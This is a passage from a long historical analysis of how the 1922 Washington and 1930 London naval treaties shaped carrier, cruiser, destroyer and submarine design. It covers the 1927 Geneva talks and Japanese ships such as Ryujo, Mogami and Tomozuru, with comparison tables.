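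Japan built one such carrier, *Ryujo*, which it began in 1929. The ship was planned at about 8,000 tons, which would have left Japan's remaining carrier allowance of 27,200 tons untouched. To save weight, the designers gave her a light hull with very little protection and a single hangar.

The 1930 London treaty closed the gap while *Ryujo* was still under construction. Its new definition of a carrier, in the text at NavWeaps, includes any surface warship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". The treaty also banned guns above 6.1 inches on carriers of 10,000 tons or less. A battleship, cruiser or destroyer with a flight deck still didn't count as a carrier unless it was designed or adapted exclusively to carry aircraft.

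*Ryujo* now counted against Japan's ceiling, so her small size no longer gained Japan any extra tonnage. During construction, the navy also doubled her planned number of aircraft to 48 and added a second hangar on top of the first. This put a lot of weight high up on a narrow hull, which makes a ship roll further in heavy seas and have more trouble coming upright again.

After a Japanese torpedo boat capsized in 1934, the navy checked the stability of its other ships. It strengthened *Ryujo*'s hull and added low ballast and bulges along the sides. A typhoon damaged her in 1935, and the navy then raised her bow to keep out the sea. By the end of this work she displaced more than 10,000 tons, the threshold her designers had meant her to stay under. Somogyi and Blanton attribute the alterations to flaws in the design. The threshold explains why Japan started with such a small hull, but the decision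 to double the number of aircraft made the design's flaws much worse.

Japan later found another way to get carriers outside the ceiling, by designing tenders that it could convert quickly.

### Aircraft and the treaty's effect on naval aviation

The treaty put no limit on aircraft (Harris, 2025, *U.S. Navy and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, seminar slides), in line with Hughes's opening plan. Countries could choose how many aircraft a carrier had, how far those aircraft flew and what bombs they carried. The treaty did restrict a carrier's guns, but these were not its main weapons.

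Tonnage was therefore a poor guide to a carrier's power, and it became a worse one as aircraft improved. In 1936, *Lexington* carried 79 aircraft ready for use, all biplanes. In 1942, its sister ship *Saratoga* carried 90 monoplanes, including 37 dive bombers and 16 torpedo bombers. The hulls were almost the same as in 1927. A battleship's guns were much harder to replace than a carrier's aircraft, and the treaty largely forbade replacing them.

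Many historians think the treaty helped naval aviation. Somogyi and Blanton argue that it encouraged navies to build carriers because they had used most of their battleship allowances but little of their carrier allowances. John Kuehn's *Agents of Innovation* claims that the freeze on battleships made the US Navy stronger by 1941, because the navy put more money and thought into carriers and submarines when it had no new battleships to build. Pearlman (2010), in a review of the book, finds the case convincing. Harris suggests that without the treaty, American carriers would have been more like hybrids of carriers and gun-armed warships. This is hard to check, and even under the treaty *Lexington* and *Saratoga* had eight 8-inch guns each.

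There are reasons not to give the treaty too much credit. The US Navy was already designing large carriers before the conference met. Congress also didn't fund ships just because the treaty allowed them. After *Lexington* and *Saratoga* in 1927, the United States added no carrier until 1934 and didn't fill its ceiling until 1940.

Britain is the best comparison, because it had the same carrier ceiling as the United States and also couldn't build new battleships for most of the period. It started with more carriers than anyone else and had converted two more large ships, *Courageous* and *Glorious*, by 1930. But an article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that the British navy fell behind because it failed to adapt its command structure and its ideas about how to fight, whereas the American and Japanese navies embraced carriers. The treaty probably sped up American carrier building, most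 directly by letting the United States convert two battlecruisers into carriers. But Britain had much the same opportunity, so the treaty can't explain why the Americans made better use of their carriers.

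## Cruisers with a ship limit and no fleet ceiling, 1922 to 1930

The US Navy built *Wasp* small because it had almost used up its carrier tonnage. For cruisers, the 1922 treaty limited each new ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number or total tonnage. At the end of the First World War, most cruisers displaced between 3,000 and 5,000 tons and had 6-inch guns. By the end of 1930, the five navies had built, begun or authorised 64 cruisers with 8-inch guns, and all but six were to displace the full 10,000 tons.

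### Why the conference set no total for cruisers

Britain objected to Hughes's proposed total because it needed cruisers to protect merchant ships, and Beatty argued at Washington that this need did not depend on the size of other navies. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, explains that two battle fleets of roughly equal strength can deter each other. But a navy needs many cruisers to hunt down a single raider. The number depends on the length of its trade routes, the shipping on them and the bases nearby. Two countries can both accept equal battle fleets, but no pair of cruiser totals will satisfy them if each wants twice as many as the other.

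France sided with Britain for its own reasons. Its prime minister, Aristide Briand, accepted a low ceiling on French battleships after Hughes appealed to him directly. To placate his navy, he told his delegates to join Britain in refusing to discuss smaller ships, in which France wanted to stay ahead of Italy. Because the French refused first, Britain never had to say openly that it rejected equality with the United States in cruisers. Balfour had accepted Hughes's figure of 450,000 tons, but he meant it to cover only ships that served with the battle fleet, not those patrolling trade routes. The Americans thought Britain had agreed to equality and didn't discover otherwise until 1927.

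Cruisers were also easy to leave out. According to Hall, most of the navies had plenty of small ships left over from the war, nobody was yet racing to build more, and finance ministries cared much more about battleships.

### Where the limit of 10,000 tons came from

The usual explanation is that the limit protected ships Britain already had. Naval Gazing traces the limit to the Hawkins class, cruisers of 9,750 tons with seven 7.5-inch guns that Britain had begun building during the war. Some were still unfinished in 1922, so a much lower limit would have forced Britain to abandon nearly new ships or ask for another exception like the one for *Hood*.

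But American designers also wanted cruisers of about this size. The US Navy thought the Hawkins class was superior to every cruiser it had, and since 1918 it had been studying how to respond. It wanted a ship more powerful than a Hawkins that could cross the Pacific. Hall likewise describes the United States as preparing to match the British ships before the conference met.

The gun limit fits the American explanation better. Britain needed a limit of only 7.5 inches for its own ships, and even a lower limit would not have affected the Hawkins class, because the treaty's gun rule applied only to cruisers begun later. The two explanations are compatible, since Britain had reason to oppose a much lower tonnage limit because of the Hawkins class, and the Americans had little reason to propose one given their own plans.

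How high the cruiser limit was set matters more than who wanted it. The limit was two to three times the size of an ordinary cruiser and slightly above the largest modern one, so it ruled out almost nothing that anyone was building in 1922. The battleship limit of 35,000 tons, by contrast, ruled out the next generation of American, British and Japanese capital ships.

### How the maximum became the standard

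Britain, Japan and France began their first treaty cruisers in the autumn of 1924. Italy followed in 1925 and the United States in 1926, although Congress had authorised eight ships in 1924. The table shows each navy's first class and, in the last column, the total number of cruisers with 8-inch guns (or Japan's 7.9-inch version) that the navy had built, begun or authorised by the end of 1930.

| Navy | First treaty cruisers | Begun | Completed | Declared tons each | Main guns | 8-inch cruisers by 1930 |
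|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | Kent class (7 ships) | 1924–25 | 1928 | 10,000 | Eight 8-inch | 15 |
| United States | *Pensacola* and *Salt Lake City* | 1926–27 | 1929–30 | 9,100 | Ten 8-inch | 23 |
| Japan | Myoko class (4 ships) | 1924–25 | 1928–29 | 10,000 | Ten 7.9-inch | 12 |
| France | *Duquesne* and *Tourville* | 1924–25 | 1928–29 | 10,000 | Eight 8-inch | 7 |
| Italy | *Trento* and *Trieste* | 1925 | 1928–29 | 10,000 | Eight 8-inch | 7 |

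The American figure includes fifteen ships that Congress authorised only in 1929, and the 1930 treaty stopped the navy from completing some of them.

An essay at StMU Research Scholars, a university site for student research, sums up the pattern as "The ceiling had become the floor." A cruiser on a distant trade route might meet an enemy cruiser with no help nearby, and if it was smaller than the maximum, the enemy ship might be larger. Under a fleet ceiling, a navy that accepted this risk could have built more ships in return, but without one, the only benefit of building smaller ships was their lower cost.

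Britain built its last two 8-inch cruisers, *York* and *Exeter*, smaller than the treaty allowed, mainly to save money. They were about 8,400 tons and had six guns each. The other four ships below the maximum were Japan's *Furutaka*, which Japan had designed before the treaty, and her three near-sisters, all of 7,100 tons.

The missing fleet ceiling also meant that nothing preserved the ratio between the navies. Hall gives these figures for 1926:

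| Country | All cruisers, built or building | Total tonnage | 10,000-ton cruisers building | 10,000-ton cruisers authorised or planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 63 | 380,670 | 11 | 2 |
| United States | 40 | 334,560 | 2 | 6 |
| Japan | 43 | 289,701 | 6 | 4 |

The treaty's battleship ceilings held Japan to 60 percent of American tonnage, but Japan had ten new 10,000-ton cruisers under construction or planned, while the United States had eight. The treaty allowed this, and the Americans could close the gap only by building more ships.

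### Fitting a cruiser into 10,000 tons

Every navy chose guns of the maximum calibre or very close to it. An 8-inch gun fired a 250-pound shell more than 14 miles, whereas a 6-inch gun fired a 100-pound shell about 10 miles. Because displacement was fixed, designers then had to make trade-offs mainly between the number of guns, speed, armour and range.

High speed required large engines because the power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed. *Pensacola* needed 107,000 horsepower to reach 32.5 knots. By the cube rule, about 84,000 would have been enough for 30 knots, so the last 2.5 knots took more than a fifth of her engine power. A fast ship also needs a long, slender hull, which weighs more and takes more armour to cover.

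Extra range used up less of a cruiser's tonnage limit, because standard displacement excluded fuel, though it included the larger hull needed to hold it. *Pensacola* displaced 9,100 tons by the treaty's measure and about 11,500 fully loaded, and most of the difference was fuel and boiler water.

The first treaty cruisers show how differently the navies made these choices:

| Ship | Main guns | Designed speed (knots) | Side armour (inches) |
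|---|---|---|---|
| *Pensacola* (United States) | Ten 8-inch | 32.5 | 2.5 to 4 |
| *Kent* (Britain) | Eight 8-inch | 31.5 | 1, but thicker around the magazines |
| *Myoko* (Japan) | Ten 7.9-inch | 35.5 | 4 |
| *Trento* (Italy) | Eight 8-inch | 36 | 2.8 |
| *Duquesne* (France) | Eight 8-inch | 34 | None |

Japan and Italy exceeded the 10,000-ton limit, which helped make *Myoko* look better than *Pensacola* in almost every way, and *Trento* look faster and better protected than *Kent*. The other three ships show more fairly what a navy could build within the limit. France gave up armour for speed, and Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, calls its first two ships "virtually unprotected". Britain accepted the lowest speed and thin sides to get a roomy, seaworthy ship with a long range. The United States fitted two more guns than Britain and more side armour, but not enough to keep out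 8-inch shells. *Pensacola* was also top-heavy and rolled badly, partly because her designers had placed the heavier triple turrets above the lighter twin ones.

Any of these ships could therefore easily destroy another. Captain A. H. Van Keuren, a naval constructor who advised the American delegation in London in 1930, called the 8-inch cruiser "an artificial type". He thought it broke the rules of good design because the navy had sacrificed protection for speed and heavy guns. Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, describes this as a devastating attack.

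Designers shifted weight back into armour in the later classes. France gave *Suffren*, begun in 1926, a 2-inch belt and accepted about 2 knots less speed than *Duquesne*. France's last 8-inch cruiser, *Algérie*, had a belt of more than 4 inches and a designed speed of 31 knots. Italy increased belt thickness from 2.8 inches in *Trento* to 5.9 inches in *Zara* and reduced speed from 36 to 32 knots, though *Zara* exceeded the limit by even more. The United States cut the number of guns from ten to nine in the Northampton class, which let it use three triple turrets instead of four turrets of two kinds. Its New Orleans class, begun in 1930, had belts up to 5 inches thick and about the same speed as *Pensacola*.

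The Americans could add this armour partly because *Pensacola*'s designers had been so careful with weight that she came out 900 tons under the 10,000-ton limit. Later designers could measure finished ships, so they could get closer to the limit without the risk of exceeding it.

### The charge that the treaty forced a new type on navies

*Treaty Cruisers*, a 1931 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's journal *Proceedings*, argued that the treaty had created a type of ship that nobody needed but no navy could now do without. The war had favoured very large battlecruisers and fast light cruisers with 6-inch guns. The treaty then stopped navies from building battlecruisers and set a maximum for cruisers, and every navy built to that maximum because its rivals did.

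The article found few uses for the treaty cruiser. Its crew could see no further than a smaller scout's, and its 8-inch guns were worse at stopping a torpedo attack, because a 6-inch gun fires two or three times as many shots a minute. By Hall's shell weights, a 6-inch gun fires 200 to 300 pounds of shell in the time an 8-inch gun fires 250. The 8-inch gun's advantages were longer range and the ability to penetrate thicker armour. The article concluded that treaty cruisers were good mainly for hunting the light cruisers that attacked merchant shipping, and that many of these could outrun them.

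The article also argued that treaty cruisers raised the cost of other ships. A carrier now needed 8-inch guns, high speed or a strong escort to survive meeting one. Destroyers had to grow because they had a new target for their torpedoes, and navies might eventually want small battlecruisers to hunt the cruisers. According to the article, the treaty's drafters had not foreseen any of this.

Whether the charge is right depends on what navies would have built without the limit. French shipbuilding supports the article's claim. The three cruisers France began in 1922 and 1923 had 6.1-inch guns and displaced about 7,250 tons, but in 1924 it moved to 8-inch guns and 10,000 tons. The most recent American cruisers, the Omaha class, had 6-inch guns, close to the size on the earlier French ships.

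Other evidence points the other way. Britain had already built the Hawkins class, the United States was planning a reply, and Japan had chosen 7.9-inch guns for *Furutaka* in 1921. The article also wrongly lists Britain's County class among the light cruisers that navies were building before the treaty. Britain designed that class, *Kent* and her successors, to the treaty's limit.

Without a limit, the largest cruisers might also have outgrown 10,000 tons, much as American battleships had doubled in size in little more than a decade. The German *Deutschland*, begun in 1929, suggests how cruisers' guns might have grown. The Washington treaty did not bind Germany, but the peace treaty of 1919 limited its new armoured ships to 10,000 tons. The *Deutschland* was nominally of that size and had six 11-inch guns.

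Without the treaty, navies would probably have built a few big cruisers and many more of 6,000 to 8,000 tons. The treaty probably made the average new cruiser larger and the largest ones smaller. It is hard to tell whether that raised total spending. The ban on new battleships also shifted navies' money and rivalries to other kinds of ships. Hall points out that once the treaty had limited battleships and carriers, the United States could challenge Britain's naval supremacy only with cruisers. At least part of the spending that the article attributed to the cruiser limit therefore resulted from the restrictions on battleships.

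### The Geneva conference of 1927

In February 1927, President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four signatories to a conference on smaller warships. Congress was pressing him to build more cruisers, and he wanted to limit naval spending. France and Italy refused, so only the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva, from 20 June to 4 August.

The Americans proposed to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to every class of warship. They offered cruiser fleet ceilings of 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain, and 150,000 to 180,000 tons for Japan. Each country could build cruisers of any size up to the existing limit of 10,000 tons. Britain would accept the ratio for cruisers with 8-inch guns but wanted a lower ship limit for all the others. The plan drawn up by the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, set that limit at 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. The number of these smaller cruisers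 each country could have would depend on its needs.

The Admiralty estimated that Britain needed 70 cruisers, 25 for the battle fleet and 45 to protect trade. At any time, 12 of the 45 would be refitting or refuelling. The other 33 would have to cover 80,000 miles of trade routes, about one ship for every 2,500 miles. The same method, applied to other countries' shipping, gave 47 cruisers for the United States and 21 for Japan.

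The two plans were incompatible. Under a ceiling of 300,000 tons, 70 cruisers would have to average less than 4,300 tons each, but the Americans wanted as many 10,000-ton ships as they could get. Rear Admiral Hilary Jones, the senior American naval delegate, later agreed to consider 400,000 tons, but only if the United States could have 25 of the large ships. Britain's 70 cruisers would still have averaged only 5,700 tons each. American estimates of what Britain really wanted went as high as 600,000 tons. Frank Kellogg, the Secretary of State, told the British ambassador that agreeing to anything like that would make his government a "laughing stock".

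Both navies had practical reasons for their preferences. Britain had bases all over the world, so its cruisers did not need to carry fuel for long voyages. The United States had few bases, and the 1931 article estimated that it needed ships of at least 9,000 tons where Britain could manage with 6,500. The Americans also worried about British merchant ships because Britain, according to Braisted, had five times as many large liners that it could convert to cruisers in wartime. These could mount 6-inch guns, so an American navy restricted to the same calibre would have lost an important advantage.

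The British delegates warned that a limit on total tonnage alone would make 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns the standard for every new cruiser. The warning was reasonable, since this was already happening. But Britain had begun thirteen such ships and was now asking others to stop. Hall also doubts that Britain needed 45 cruisers to protect trade, because submarines had nearly starved it in the war, and destroyers were the defence against them.

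Negotiators came close to a compromise in July. British and Japanese delegates worked out a combined ceiling of 500,000 tons for cruisers and destroyers, with an extra quarter for old ships. Britain would have had twelve cruisers with 8-inch guns and Japan eight. The Americans seemed willing to consider it. But Beatty, the professional head of the British navy, refused to accept equality with the United States in every class, and the British government recalled its delegates to London. When they returned to Geneva, they proposed 590,000 tons including submarines and insisted on limiting new small cruisers to 6,000 tons and 6-inch guns. The Americans would not give up 8-inch guns on any cruiser.

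Allen Dulles, the American delegation's legal adviser, tried to rescue the talks by proposing an escape clause. Under it, a country that felt threatened by another's cruisers could call a new conference and, if that failed, leave the treaty on a year's notice. Lord Cecil, one of the two chief British delegates, wanted any plan to build new 8-inch cruisers to be sufficient grounds for reopening the talks. He threatened to resign if his government would not compromise on the guns. The government refused, the conference ended the next day, and Cecil resigned later that month.

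The governments had also prepared badly. Neither had asked the other beforehand what it would accept, and the admirals dominated the discussions. But better diplomacy would not have removed the main problem, which was that each government wanted to restrict the part of cruiser building that mattered more to the other. The Americans wanted a fleet ceiling that left them free to build large ships, while the British wanted a ship limit that left them free to build many small ones.

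### The American cruiser programme

The failure strengthened the members of Congress who wanted a bigger navy. The chairman of the House Naval Affairs Committee proposed 71 new ships over nine years for $740 million, including twenty-five 10,000-ton cruisers. Churches and peace groups campaigned against the plan, and Congress cut it to fifteen cruisers and one carrier, the future *Ranger*, for $275 million. The House passed the smaller bill in March 1928, but the Senate put it off until after that year's elections.

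In July 1928 Britain gave the bill's supporters another argument by announcing a provisional deal with France to limit only cruisers with guns above 6 inches and submarines above 600 tons. The deal would have restricted the cruisers the Americans wanted and left Britain's preferred type unlimited. The American press was furious, and Coolidge publicly urged the Senate to act. The Senate passed the bill 68 to 12, and Coolidge signed it in February 1929.

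Braisted calculates that this brought the United States to 33 cruisers built, building or authorised, 23 of them with 8-inch guns. Together they would total just over 300,000 tons, almost exactly the upper ceiling the Americans had proposed at Geneva. The Americans had therefore authorised the fleet they wanted, but had no treaty to hold Britain to the same total. Most of these ships had not yet been built, and in 1930 Japan was still ahead in finished cruisers.

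The ship limit alone had made different navies' cruisers more alike, but it had not stopped two governments from competing over how many to have. By 1928, American naval planners were urging the department to update its plans for a war with Britain.

### Large destroyers and submarines

Destroyers and submarines also had no fleet ceiling, and the limit of 10,000 tons was too high to affect them. A typical British or American destroyer at the end of the war displaced about 1,250 tons and had 4-inch guns. France began building destroyers of about 2,100 tons in 1922. In 1926, Japan began the Fubuki class, which eventually included 24 destroyers of about 1,750 tons, each with six 5-inch guns and nine torpedo tubes.

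The 1931 article attributed such growth partly to the treaty cruiser. But France, which was competing with Italy, began its large destroyers before any country had started a treaty cruiser. Japan had another motive, because the treaty prevented it from matching the American battleship fleet and torpedoes could sink some of those battleships. The battleship ceilings are therefore at least as likely as the treaty cruiser to explain Japan's Fubuki class.

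Destroyers also show roughly how ships grew when no limit was close enough to matter. The Fubuki class was 40 percent larger than a typical wartime destroyer, and the French ships were about 70 percent larger, whereas a treaty cruiser was at least twice the size of most wartime cruisers. This fits the claim that the cruiser limit gave navies a target to build up to. The evidence is weak, though, because navies needed many destroyers and so had to keep them cheap.

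Submarines grew too. Most wartime boats meant for European waters displaced between 500 and 1,000 tons on the surface. In 1927, France began building *Surcouf*, a submarine of nearly 2,900 tons designed to attack merchant ships far from home. It carried two 8-inch guns, the largest calibre the treaty allowed on any new warship smaller than a battleship.

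## The 1930 London treaty adds fleet ceilings for smaller warships

The five governments met again in London in January 1930. According to Naval Gazing (2019), these talks succeeded where Geneva had failed because nobody wanted a second failure and the collapse of the world economy had left governments short of money. The British and American governments also gave diplomats precedence over their admirals, according to the Eden Camp museum's *The London Naval Conference*. President Herbert Hoover and Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, had already discussed the cruiser dispute in person in 1929.

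The London treaty, signed on 22 April 1930, kept the limit on each cruiser at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. It added fleet ceilings for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but only for the United States, the British Empire and Japan.

### Splitting the cruisers by gun calibre

The treaty divided cruisers into two groups and gave each its own ceiling. Ships with guns above 6.1 inches became known as heavy cruisers, and the rest as light cruisers. The treaty also limited the number of heavy cruisers.

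| Class | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (tons) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers (ships) | 18 | 15 | 12 | 67% |
| Light cruisers (tons) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (tons) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines (tons) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total (tons) | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

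At Geneva, the United States and Britain had each wanted to restrict the kind of cruiser the other preferred. The London treaty's separate limits for heavy and light cruisers let each country have more of the kind it wanted. The Americans got 33,200 more tons of heavy cruisers than the British, who got 48,700 more tons of light ones. Britain also wanted fewer cruisers than the 70 it had asked for at Geneva. In a statement published by the American Presidency Project, Hoover put the reduction at about 20. A fleet of 50 with 15 heavy cruisers would have had 35 light ones, averaging about 5,500 tons each.

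The United States was still allowed less total cruiser tonnage than Britain, 323,500 tons against 339,000. The treaty let it make up the difference by giving up any of its last three heavy cruisers in return for 15,166 tons of light cruisers each. If it gave up all three, it would have 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers and 188,998 of light ones, only two tons short of the British total. The Americans could therefore choose between more ships with 8-inch guns and a total tonnage nearly equal to Britain's. At this exchange rate, a ton of heavy cruiser was worth about one and a half tons of light cruiser.

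The American delegates had first proposed giving each country the option to copy the other's cruiser fleet exactly, which Time's *Brutal Parallels* reported was Hoover's own idea. The final treaty gave that option only to the United States.

A timetable for American heavy cruisers made the terms easier for Japan to accept. The United States was not allowed to finish its sixteenth before 1936, its seventeenth before 1937 or its eighteenth before 1938, so it would have at most sixteen, or about 160,000 tons, when the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Japan's 108,400 tons would be 68 percent of that, close to the 70 percent its navy wanted, although the ceilings themselves gave it only 60 percent.

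The London treaty still let a light cruiser displace 10,000 tons, as much as a heavy one, although Britain had sought a lower limit for light cruisers at Geneva.

### Destroyers, submarines and a limit on the share of large ships

For the three countries with ceilings, a destroyer was a surface warship of at most 1,850 tons with guns no larger than 5.1 inches. A country could build a bigger ship, but it counted as a cruiser and used up cruiser tonnage. The treaty let countries move tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10 percent of the ceiling for the category receiving it.

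It also allowed no more than 16 percent of a country's destroyer tonnage to be in ships above 1,500 tons. This was a third kind of limit, a cap on the share of the fleet that could consist of large ships, in addition to the limits on whole fleets and single ships. For the United States and Britain, 16 percent came to 24,000 tons, enough for twelve destroyers of the maximum 1,850 tons. If either country built the largest ships allowed, it could therefore have twelve of 1,850 tons and 85 of 1,500 tons, rather than the 81 of 1,850 tons that its ceiling would otherwise have permitted.

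The rule let navies have some large destroyers, which often led groups of smaller ones, without letting the large type become standard. The US Navy later built thirteen ships of 1,850 tons each, a total of 24,050 tons, almost exactly its share.

Japan was far over the 16 percent limit from the start. Its 24 Fubuki-class destroyers totalled about 42,000 tons, or 40 percent of its destroyer ceiling, when the rule allowed 16,880 tons. The treaty let Japan keep them, but Japan could not begin another destroyer above 1,500 tons until the share had fallen to 16 percent. Its next class, the Hatsuharu, was planned at 1,400 tons.

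The treaty limited each submarine to 2,000 tons and 5.1-inch guns. As exceptions, each country could have three boats of up to 2,800 tons with 6.1-inch guns, and France could keep *Surcouf* with its 8-inch guns. Unlike the fleet ceilings, these limits were in the part of the treaty meant for all five countries.

### How the ceilings took effect

The ceilings applied to the ships a country had in service on 31 December 1936, the day the treaty expired. Until then, each country had to scrap its excess tonnage gradually, and other rules limited how fast it could build new ships. A navy could generally replace a cruiser only when the cruiser was 16 or 20 years old, depending on when its construction had begun. For destroyers the ages were 12 or 16 years, and for submarines 13. Navies could start building replacements two or three years before the old ships reached these ages. Apart from cruisers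 already under construction in April 1930, Britain could complete only 91,000 tons of new cruisers by the end of 1936.

The treaty also extended the 1922 reporting rules, which had covered only capital ships and carriers, to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Within a month of starting or finishing one of these vessels, a country had to tell the other signatories the ship's tonnage, dimensions and largest gun, using its own figures as before.

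France and Italy signed the treaty but did not accept the ceilings. Italy insisted on equality with France. France refused because it had to defend an Atlantic coast and distant colonies as well as its Mediterranean coast. It would not make concessions without a promise of military help, which Britain was unwilling to give. The treaty left any ceilings for the two countries to a later agreement.

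Their absence was mainly a problem for Britain, which had to consider the French and Italian fleets when deciding how many ships it needed. Article 21 therefore included an escalator clause, which let a country exceed its ceilings if building by a state not bound by them threatened its security. The country decided for itself whether this had happened, but it had to tell the others how much extra tonnage it needed and why. They could then increase their own tonnage in the same class by the same proportion. French building could thus have led the United States and Japan to build more, even if France had no dispute with either.

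### Mogami, Brooklyn and Southampton

Japan's twelve heavy cruisers filled its quota, so its navy gave up plans for more and turned to light cruisers. *Mogami light / heavy cruisers*, an entry in the online warship reference Navypedia, gives the tonnage Japan could still build by the end of 1936 as 50,955. The naval staff divided this into four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450, leaving 55 tons. As with the American carrier *Wasp*, the tonnage left under the ceiling determined the size of the ships.

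The staff then asked for more than an 8,500-ton ship could carry. *Mogami*, the first of the four, was to have fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five triple turrets, a speed of 37 knots, and magazines protected against 8-inch shells. The staff also wanted to be able to replace the turrets quickly with twin 8-inch ones. The designers welded much of the hull to save weight, but the 1931 design still came to 9,500 tons. Japan declared 8,500. When British intelligence officers reported this figure in 1935, the head of British warship design concluded that the Japanese were either lying or building their ships out of cardboard.

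The planned 9,500 tons was still under the limit for a single ship, so the false figure mainly helped Japan stay under its fleet ceiling. Four ships at their planned weight would have used 38,000 tons of the fleet allowance instead of 34,000, leaving room for one more ship of that size rather than two.

*Mogami*'s hull was so weak that it bent out of shape on trials, even in slight seas. After a typhoon damaged her and her sister *Mikuma* in 1935, the navy replaced many of the welds with rivets and added bulges along the sides. It rebuilt the other two, *Suzuya* and *Kumano*, before they entered service in October 1937, and their standard displacement rose to 11,200 tons. That also put them over the old limit for a single ship, but the treaties had expired ten months earlier.

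Japan fitted ten 8-inch guns to each of the four ships between January 1939 and April 1940, two to three years after the treaty expired, so the rearmament was legal. Preparing for it probably was too, because the treaty classified cruisers by the guns they carried. Article 5 banned carriers designed for heavier guns than the treaty allowed, but the treaty had no such rule for cruisers. Japan could build a ship that counted as a light cruiser until 1936 and could become a heavy one afterwards.

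The United States and Britain answered with large light cruisers of their own.

| Ship | Begun | Completed | Standard displacement (tons) | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mogami* (Japan) | October 1931 | July 1935 | 8,500 declared, 9,500 as designed | Fifteen 6.1-inch |
| *Southampton* (Britain) | November 1934 | March 1937 | 9,100 | Twelve 6-inch |
| *Brooklyn* (United States) | March 1935 | September 1937 | About 9,770 | Fifteen 6-inch |

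Gun calibre was a poor way to separate strong ships from weak ones. At the shell weights and rates of fire of earlier cruisers, *Brooklyn*'s fifteen guns could fire 3,000 to 4,500 pounds of shell in the time that ten 8-inch guns fired 2,500. The heavy cruiser kept its advantage at long range, but *Brooklyn* could match it at shorter ranges.

*Southampton* was the bigger departure, because Britain had spent years arguing for small cruisers. Britain's allowance of 91,000 tons was enough for thirteen ships of 7,000 tons, roughly the size of the light cruisers it had begun after 1930, but only ten of *Southampton*'s size. Britain needed many cruisers to patrol its trade routes, but it decided it also needed some that could fight a *Mogami*.

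Under the fleet ceilings, navies could still choose fewer, larger ships. Japan did so first, which gave its rivals a reason to follow. Britain's proposal at Geneva to limit light cruisers to 7,500 tons would have prevented this competition if Japan had declared its tonnage honestly.

### Exempt vessels and the loss of Tomozuru

Some warships did not count against any ceiling. Article 8 exempted all surface warships of 600 tons or less, whatever their guns, torpedoes or speed. Ships between 600 and 2,000 tons were exempt only if they had no torpedoes, no gun above 6.1 inches, no more than four guns above 3 inches, and a designed speed of 20 knots or less. A similar exemption covered unarmoured support ships. A country could build any number of exempt vessels and did not have to report them.

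The rules for the larger group suited slow patrol and escort ships. But below 600 tons, a navy could build a fast torpedo boat that did much the same job as a small destroyer. Japan, Italy and France did so, and Britain built small escort ships under the same exemption.

Hideo Kobayashi's *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, an engineering case study, traces the Japanese boats directly to the fleet ceiling. In 1931 the navy wanted destroyers of 1,400 and 1,000 tons. It built the larger type as the Hatsuharu class but had too little destroyer tonnage left for the smaller one, so it built the Chidori class instead. These were torpedo boats, exempt from the ceiling and meant to do the same work near the Japanese coast.

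The navy wanted each boat to have three 5-inch guns of the kind used on destroyers, four torpedo tubes and a speed of 30 knots. Weapons made up 22.7 percent of each boat's displacement, according to Navypedia, and the boats were much more heavily armed than their French and Italian counterparts. Most of that weight was high up, which made the boats unstable, like the carrier *Ryujo*.

The builders had clear warnings. When they weighed *Chidori* after its launch in April 1933, the ship was 30 tons too heavy and its centre of gravity was 30 centimetres higher than planned. On trials that autumn, it leaned more than 30 degrees in a moderate turn at 28 knots. The navy stopped the test, added bulges to the ship's sides, repeated the trials and accepted the ship.

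Her sister *Tomozuru* entered service on 24 February 1934. She capsized in the early hours of 12 March while returning to the port of Sasebo from an exercise in rough weather. A hundred of her crew died, including the captain. She had a full load of torpedoes but was short of fuel and water, which were stored low in the hull and would have made her steadier. Kobayashi reports that she probably could not have recovered from a roll of 50 degrees.

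After the accident the navy altered *Ryujo*, the Mogamis and many other ships. It salvaged *Tomozuru* and rebuilt it, along with the other Chidoris, with lighter guns and half as many torpedo tubes. It completed only four of the twenty Chidoris it had planned. The Otori class that followed displaced 840 tons, too much for a vessel with torpedo tubes to be exempt. The navy therefore needed about 40 percent more than the exempt tonnage to build a torpedo boat of this kind that it considered safe.

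### The typhoon of 1935

Japan assembled its Fourth Fleet for the 1935 naval exercises. On 26 September a typhoon struck the fleet about 250 miles off the country's north-eastern coast. The waves broke the bows off two Fubuki-class destroyers, *Hatsuyuki* and *Yugiri*, and damaged many other ships, including the carriers *Ryujo* and *Hosho*.

Two days later, the Auckland Star's *Fierce Typhoon* (1935) reported that four destroyers and a carrier had collided, with one sailor dead and 54 swept overboard. Kobayashi's *The 4th Fleet incident* describes strict secrecy about what had really happened, but a navy official did answer questions about the damage in the Japanese parliament in May 1936, according to *"Structural Disaster" Long Before Fukushima* (Matsumoto, 2013). The official put the cost at 2.8 million yen but gave no information about the men who had died in the bows.

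Kobayashi and Matsumoto both blame the treaties for pushing the navy to put heavy weapons on light hulls. Their explanation is convincing for *Tomozuru* but much less so for the two broken destroyers. Japan began *Hatsuyuki* in April 1927, according to TracesOfWar's *Japanese Fubuki-class (1927) Destroyers*. That was three years before the fleet ceiling on destroyers, so the navy could have made the class heavier or built more of them without breaking any treaty.

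The battleship ceilings may have contributed indirectly, by encouraging Japan to build powerful destroyers. But the direct cause was the design. To save weight, the designers had made the hull weaker towards the bow, where they expected less strain, and the waves were larger than they had allowed for. In July 1935, an officer investigating wrinkled plating on *Murakumo*, another ship of the class, had found that the hull was seriously weak. He advised the navy to reconsider sending these destroyers on the exercise, but his superior rejected the advice for fear of embarrassment, and the navy strengthened only *Murakumo*.

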